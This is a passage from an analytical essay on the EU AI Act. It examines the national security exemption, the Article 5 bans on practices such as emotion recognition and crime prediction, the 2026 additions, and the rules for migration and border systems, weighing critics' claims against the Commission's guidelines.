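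Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, concludes that the exemption contravenes this case law because the Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas Article 2(3) also covers private companies. According to Vogiatzoglou, the clause is the latest step in a long dispute. After the 2020 rulings, member states put almost the same wording into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, and when that law stalled, they got the wording into the AI Act. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control, also says the exemption conflicts with EU case law and predicts litigation.

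The conflict is less certain than Day and colleagues suggest. In 2020 the Court was interpreting an existing directive that already covered telecoms companies. It did not rule that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service, and lawmakers are normally free to leave something out of a new law. The telecoms companies were also under a legal duty to process their customers' data, whereas a company that sells face-matching software to an intelligence service does so by choice. The rulings therefore undermine the argument that Article 4(2) required such a wide exemption, but they do not establish that the exemption is unlawful. Vogiatzoglou also qualifies that conclusion with "arguably".

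### What still limits the exemption

A system exempt from the AI Act may still be subject to other laws. EU data protection law has its own exclusion for national security, but the Court's narrow reading applies to it. According to Vogiatzoglou, data protection law and the Charter both apply if an intelligence service uses personal data that an internet provider or the police originally collected. A service that relied on its own cameras and watchlist would probably fall outside both, but it might not if it took the video from a private railway company.

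The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state and does not exclude national security. The phrase "rights-free zone" is therefore an exaggeration, and Day and colleagues soften it elsewhere in the paper to "largely digital rights-free". The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Investigate Europe that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national and constitutional laws still protect people's rights. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that such oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Without the exemption, the AI Act would have required some checks beforehand.

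Vogiatzoglou doubts that governments will use the exemption much. Intelligence agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI themselves, and a vendor that wanted to avoid the Act would have to build a separate version for a small market. These constraints may well keep technical standards up. But the Act's bans still don't apply to intelligence services, which can buy the same compliant product as the police and use it in ways the police are forbidden to.

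### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Day and colleagues claim that the AI Act also set a bad example abroad. They say it "tipped the scales" towards a similarly broad exemption in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

Article 3(2) of the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, does not require states to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. This wording is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption. But the convention includes an understanding that states will conduct these activities in line with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions, a condition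 missing from Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The convention does not cover matters of national defence.

The timing gives the claim some support. A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, ten days after the AI Act deal, still contained four options for national security. One would have let states restrict particular provisions only where necessary to protect essential security interests. The final Council of Europe text is closer to the broadest option and drops the word "essential". The negotiating committee approved it in the week of 11 March 2024, the same week the European Parliament passed the AI Act.

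The EU also had a motive, since it pursued "consistency with the AI Act" in the talks, according to EU Monitor. But all four options contained some allowance for national security, and ECNL had been opposing a blanket exemption in the convention since at least September 2023. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* describes discussions dominated by the European Commission and the United States, which the AI Act does not bind. The Act probably strengthened the case for a broad exemption, but there is no proof that it was decisive.

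The exemption's influence on how the EU will apply the convention is easier to document. In a 2025 text on joining the convention, the Council of the EU cites the AI Act's exemption and Article 4(2) as limits on the positions the EU may take in its governing conference.

### Guidance and use since February 2025

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give governments little scope to present ordinary policing as national security, but only the Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of Article 2 but not the exemption.

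As of December 2026, the Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on Article 2(3), and there appears to be no documented case of a government relying on it to use a banned system. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that governments are not using the exemption, because intelligence services, unlike the police, have no duty under the Act to report their use of live facial recognition.

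## Practices left off the banned list and the lighter rules for migration and borders

Article 5 also bans some uses of biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, crime prediction and face scraping. Day and colleagues object that these bans still allow too much, especially by the police, and that the Act has no ban specific to migration.

### Biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission gives the example of software that supposedly recognises people's race from their voices or their religion from their faces. Sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, does not count as biometric categorisation.

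The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Day and colleagues call this a blanket exception for the police. It may be one if read literally, because the words about categorising set no limit on what the police may infer. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the exception more narrowly, as covering only the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. Its example is investigators who sort suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars. On that reading, police who used street cameras to pick out people who look Muslim would still break the law. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a government could argue for the wider reading.

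Day and colleagues cite the system that France introduced to identify security threats at the 2024 Paris Olympics as an example of what the exception allows. It is a poor example because the French law of May 2023 prohibited facial recognition and any processing of biometric data. The law authorised software that alerts camera operators to events such as abandoned luggage, fires, overcrowding or a person lying on the ground.

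Civil society groups argued that such software must use biometric data because it analyses how people move. Their argument has some support under the AI Act, which defines biometric data broadly, and the Commission counts gait and gestures as behavioural biometrics. But even if detecting a fallen person is biometric categorisation, it doesn't reveal race, religion or any of the other listed traits, so the French system would have been legal without any exception for the police.

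### Emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission, "emotions" includes intentions and "workplace" includes job interviews. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its staff. The ban does not cover software that analyses only written text, because text is not biometric data. It also does not cover systems that detect a driver's fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state.

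The Commission interprets the exceptions strictly. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or look for signs of burnout, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft.

Day and colleagues object mainly that the ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education. Police, courts and migration authorities may still use it, despite evidence of serious harm and a doubtful scientific basis. Recital 44 of the Act supports their objection by warning that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is as true in a police interview as in an office. The Commission explains the limit by the imbalance of power at work and in education, but an asylum seeker has even less power over the official who decides their case than most employees have over their boss.

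### Crime prediction

Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The European Commission gives these examples:

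| Probably banned | Not banned |
|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Analysing the movements of two robbery suspects who discussed buying guns on the dark web |
| Scoring children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score | Helping a judge decide on pre-trial detention with a tool trained on data such as criminal history, age group and income |
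| Selecting taxpayers for criminal investigation by dual nationality and number of children | Predicting which districts will have more burglaries |

Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, because the Commission requires any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Predictions about places are legal, but the ban can apply if the software then raises a person's score because they live in a high-crime district.

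Day and colleagues write that the ban applies only when the system "is not supporting an assessment by a police officer". The exception is narrower than this wording suggests, because an officer's hunch is not enough. Still, as the detention example shows, a tool that links income to reoffending can legally influence whether someone goes to jail, provided that the judge has other grounds to consider.

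### Scraping of facial images

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. The European Commission describes a company that collects photographs from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, converts the faces into mathematical representations and lets customers search for a match. People do not agree to be in such a database by posting a picture of themselves.

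The ban on untargeted scraping of faces does not cover scraping voices, searching for one particular person, or collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. It also does not cover databases built before February 2025, unless someone expands them through untargeted scraping. Data protection law still applies, and the Commission says this law provides no legal basis for untargeted scraping of faces. The April 2024 paper lists the ban without naming a specific loophole.

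### Liberties' requests and the Commission's guidelines

Liberties' *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) sets out what the organisation wanted from the guidelines, which the Commission published on 4 February 2025. It warned that developers would exploit any vague wording to keep their products on the market. The guidelines met few of its requests on the bans:

| Ban | What Liberties asked for | What the guidelines say |
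|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Count proxy data such as postcodes as personal characteristics | Largely met: place of residence is among the examples of personal characteristics |
| Crime prediction | Clarify whether "solely" refers to both profiling and personality traits | Met: it refers to both |
| Crime prediction | Count everything that is a crime under EU or national law | Partly met: courts can look beyond a country's own label, but administrative offences are excluded |
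| Crime prediction | Have a judge or other independent authority verify the facts | Not met: a human assessment is enough |
| Scraping | Judge person by person whether scraping is targeted | Not met: a search for a "pre-defined group" is targeted, but nobody may build a general database group by group |
| Scraping | Apply the ban according to how a tool is used, whatever its designer intended | Not met: the ban covers only tools for untargeted scraping |
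| Biometric categorisation | Include ethnicity under "race" and gender identity under "sexual orientation" | Not met: neither point is settled |
| Biometric categorisation | Limit the exception to law enforcement | Not met: it applies in every sector |

Liberties' request for a judge's involvement mattered most for the police. It pointed to forces that had drawn up lists of likely offenders from uncorroborated data, and wanted a warrant to be required where appropriate. This would have brought the rules for crime prediction closer to those for live facial recognition. But Article 5(1)(d) does not mention a judge, so the Commission could hardly have added this requirement through guidance.

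The request on biometric categorisation fits poorly with the April 2024 paper, in which Day and colleagues complained that the police exception was too wide. Nine months later, Liberties argued that law enforcement was the only exception in the law, and that the Commission had wrongly described it as covering datasets generally, "including" those of the police. The Commission kept the word, and its reading allows a company to label faces by ethnicity to check whether its training data underrepresents a group, which helps prevent discrimination. It also limits the police to labelling and filtering datasets, which partly addresses the April 2024 complaint.

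Liberties made two further sets of requests:

- **Manipulation.** Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Liberties asked how anyone would measure "significant" harm or "material" distortion. It also wanted the ban to cover systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it, and those that change people's preferences. The Act already covers distortion that is only an "effect" of a system, but it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so the question about intent was reasonable.
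- **The definition of AI.** Liberties wanted the Act to cover any system with some autonomy and some ability to infer outputs from its inputs. The Commission answered in separate guidelines two days after those on the bans. It set a low threshold for autonomy but excluded some simple systems, such as basic statistical forecasts, even if they make inferences.

Liberties often called the expected guidance "delegated acts", which are binding. But the Commission cannot use delegated acts to change the list of bans in Article 5. It can only interpret the article, and Parliament and the Council would have to add any new bans to the list.

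### The bans added in 2026

Parliament and the Council did extend Article 5 in 2026, though not in the areas that worried Liberties. The European Union's Digital Omnibus added bans on two kinds of system:

- those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
- those that generate child sexual abuse material.

Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They apply to providers whose systems are meant to produce such material, and to providers whose systems can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it if they have not taken reasonable safety measures. Users break the law only if they produce the material on purpose.

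Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers were therefore willing to reopen Article 5 when they saw an urgent harm, but left the bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction unchanged.

### What the Act says about migration

Annex III, point 7 treats four uses of AI by migration, asylum and border authorities as high-risk:

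- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing whether a person poses a security, health or irregular migration risk;
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

Day and colleagues write that the Act fails to prohibit "any use of AI in the area of migration". This is true only in the sense that no ban is specific to migration, since the general bans also apply to migration authorities. For example, an asylum office may not use software that claims to detect from an applicant's face whether he is gay, and border guards may not use AI to predict from nationality alone that a traveller will commit a crime.

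The bans on crime prediction and social scoring still leave migration authorities considerable room. The crime prediction ban does not cover estimating whether someone will overstay a visa, unless overstaying is a criminal offence. Under the social scoring ban, the European Commission says authorities may still use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp, such as whether they followed the rules, to decide on resettlement. It considers such data relevant, provided that the authorities follow EU migration law and treat people proportionately.

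Day and colleagues also fear that authorities will use forecasts of migration to help them carry out pushbacks, in which they force people back across a border without examining their claims. Forecasting systems that do not assess or identify individuals are not on the high-risk list, so almost none of the Act's duties apply to them. Recital 60 says that states must not use AI to evade their obligations to refugees, but recitals are not binding. Pushbacks that deny people access to asylum are illegal with or without AI, but the Act leaves a gap by not requiring anyone to assess or register the forecasting systems.

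### Border checkpoints and facial recognition

The ban on live facial recognition applies only in "publicly accessible spaces", which under Recital 19 do not include border control areas. According to the European Commission, the ban applies in an airport's departure hall but not in the area where officers check passports. The Commission also says it normally applies on the road to a border crossing and in a nearby forest, but not at the crossing itself.

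Police could therefore compare everyone in a passport queue with a watchlist without the court authorisation that Article 5 requires elsewhere. The system would still be high-risk. Normally, two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but Article 14(5) lets EU or national lawmakers waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

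### Example: emotion recognition in an asylum interview

Suppose an asylum office wants software that analyses an applicant's face and voice during the interview and estimates whether they are lying. The idea is not far-fetched, since the EU funded a research project called iBorderCtrl that tested automated lie detection for travellers. The Act would apply as follows:

1. **Is it banned?** Probably not. The interview room is a workplace for the official but not for the applicant, who is in the same position as the call centre's customer. The office would have to make sure that it does not assess the official's emotions.
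2. **Is it high-risk?** Yes, both as emotion recognition and as a tool similar to a polygraph. The provider cannot exempt it, because it profiles the applicant.
3. **What must the provider do?** It must manage the risks, use suitable data, document how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. If the system worked worse for people from some cultures, the provider would have to address this before selling it.
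4. **What must the asylum office do?** It must assign trained staff to oversee the system, carry out a FRIA, send the results to the market surveillance authority and register its use.
5. **What does the applicant learn?** The office must tell them that it is using the system. If the output contributes to a rejection, they can ask for an explanation of its role.

Most of these duties start in December 2027, and a system already in use by then has until August 2030 if it is unchanged, so applicants could be subject to the software for years before the main safeguards apply.

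Even then, the Act would not settle whether anyone can reliably detect lies from a face. It requires the provider to measure and disclose the system's accuracy but sets no minimum. A thorough fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) might persuade the office not to use the system, but the Act does not oblige the office to give it up.

### What the public can find out

Police and migration authorities register high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Day and colleagues conclude that these authorities "will not even have to reveal that they use risky AI". This is true for the general public, but under Article 26(11) a migration authority must tell people if it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. The police follow the looser information rules of the Law Enforcement Directive.

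The secrecy also goes further than the paper suggests because these authorities do not have to enter a summary of their FRIA even in the non-public section. They send the results separately to the market surveillance authority. For migration systems, that authority must be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. An independent regulator can therefore examine the asylum office's assessment, but journalists and refugee organisations cannot check its quality.

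There is reason for some secrecy, since a smuggler who knew which signs a border system looks for could coach people to avoid them. But this hardly justifies hiding the system's existence, or an entire assessment of its effects on people's rights. Lawmakers could have let authorities withhold only the sensitive details, as Liberties later proposed for FRIAs in general. The Digital Omnibus did not change these rules.

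### Eurodac, ETIAS and the 2030 deadline

The longest transition period is for AI in the EU's large databases on migration and security, which Annex X lists. They include:

- Eurodac, which holds biometric data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants;
- the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts;
- the Entry/Exit System, which began recording the faces and fingerprints of non-EU travellers in October 2025;
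- ETIAS, a system for screening visa-exempt travellers before they leave for Europe.

Article 111(1) gives AI components of these systems until 31 December 2030 to comply, but only if they enter service before 2 August 2027. Day and colleagues are therefore broadly right that these systems need not comply before 2030, although the bans in Article 5 already apply to them.

The delay matters for ETIAS, whose rules provide for an algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. National officials must examine any application that matches, so a match does not lead to automatic refusal. But if the indicators are biased, some groups will face more scrutiny than others. If the algorithm counts as AI, the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight may not apply to it until several years after ETIAS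 starts. Travellers have some protection in the meantime, because the regulation that set up ETIAS prohibits risk indicators based on race, religion or sexual orientation.

### Do other laws fill the gaps?

AI that the Act permits can still violate data protection or anti-discrimination law. Day and colleagues acknowledge this but say that these laws contain no lists of banned AI practices. Someone usually has to show in court that a particular use breaks a general principle, and they say relying on this has not prevented violations in the past.

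In 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Hungarian authorities could not use psychological personality tests to judge whether a Nigerian asylum seeker was gay. It relied on asylum law and the right to privacy, without needing a special ban. But the ruling came almost three years after he applied for asylum. Many asylum seekers have neither the time nor a lawyer to bring such a case, and some are deported before a court can decide.

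Data protection law may also protect people less here than it appears to. According to the European Commission, that law defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that reads emotions without identifying anyone may therefore escape the strict rules for biometric data, although the general rules on personal data still apply. A ban on emotion recognition in asylum interviews would have protected applicants more clearly than either the high-risk rules or the right to sue.
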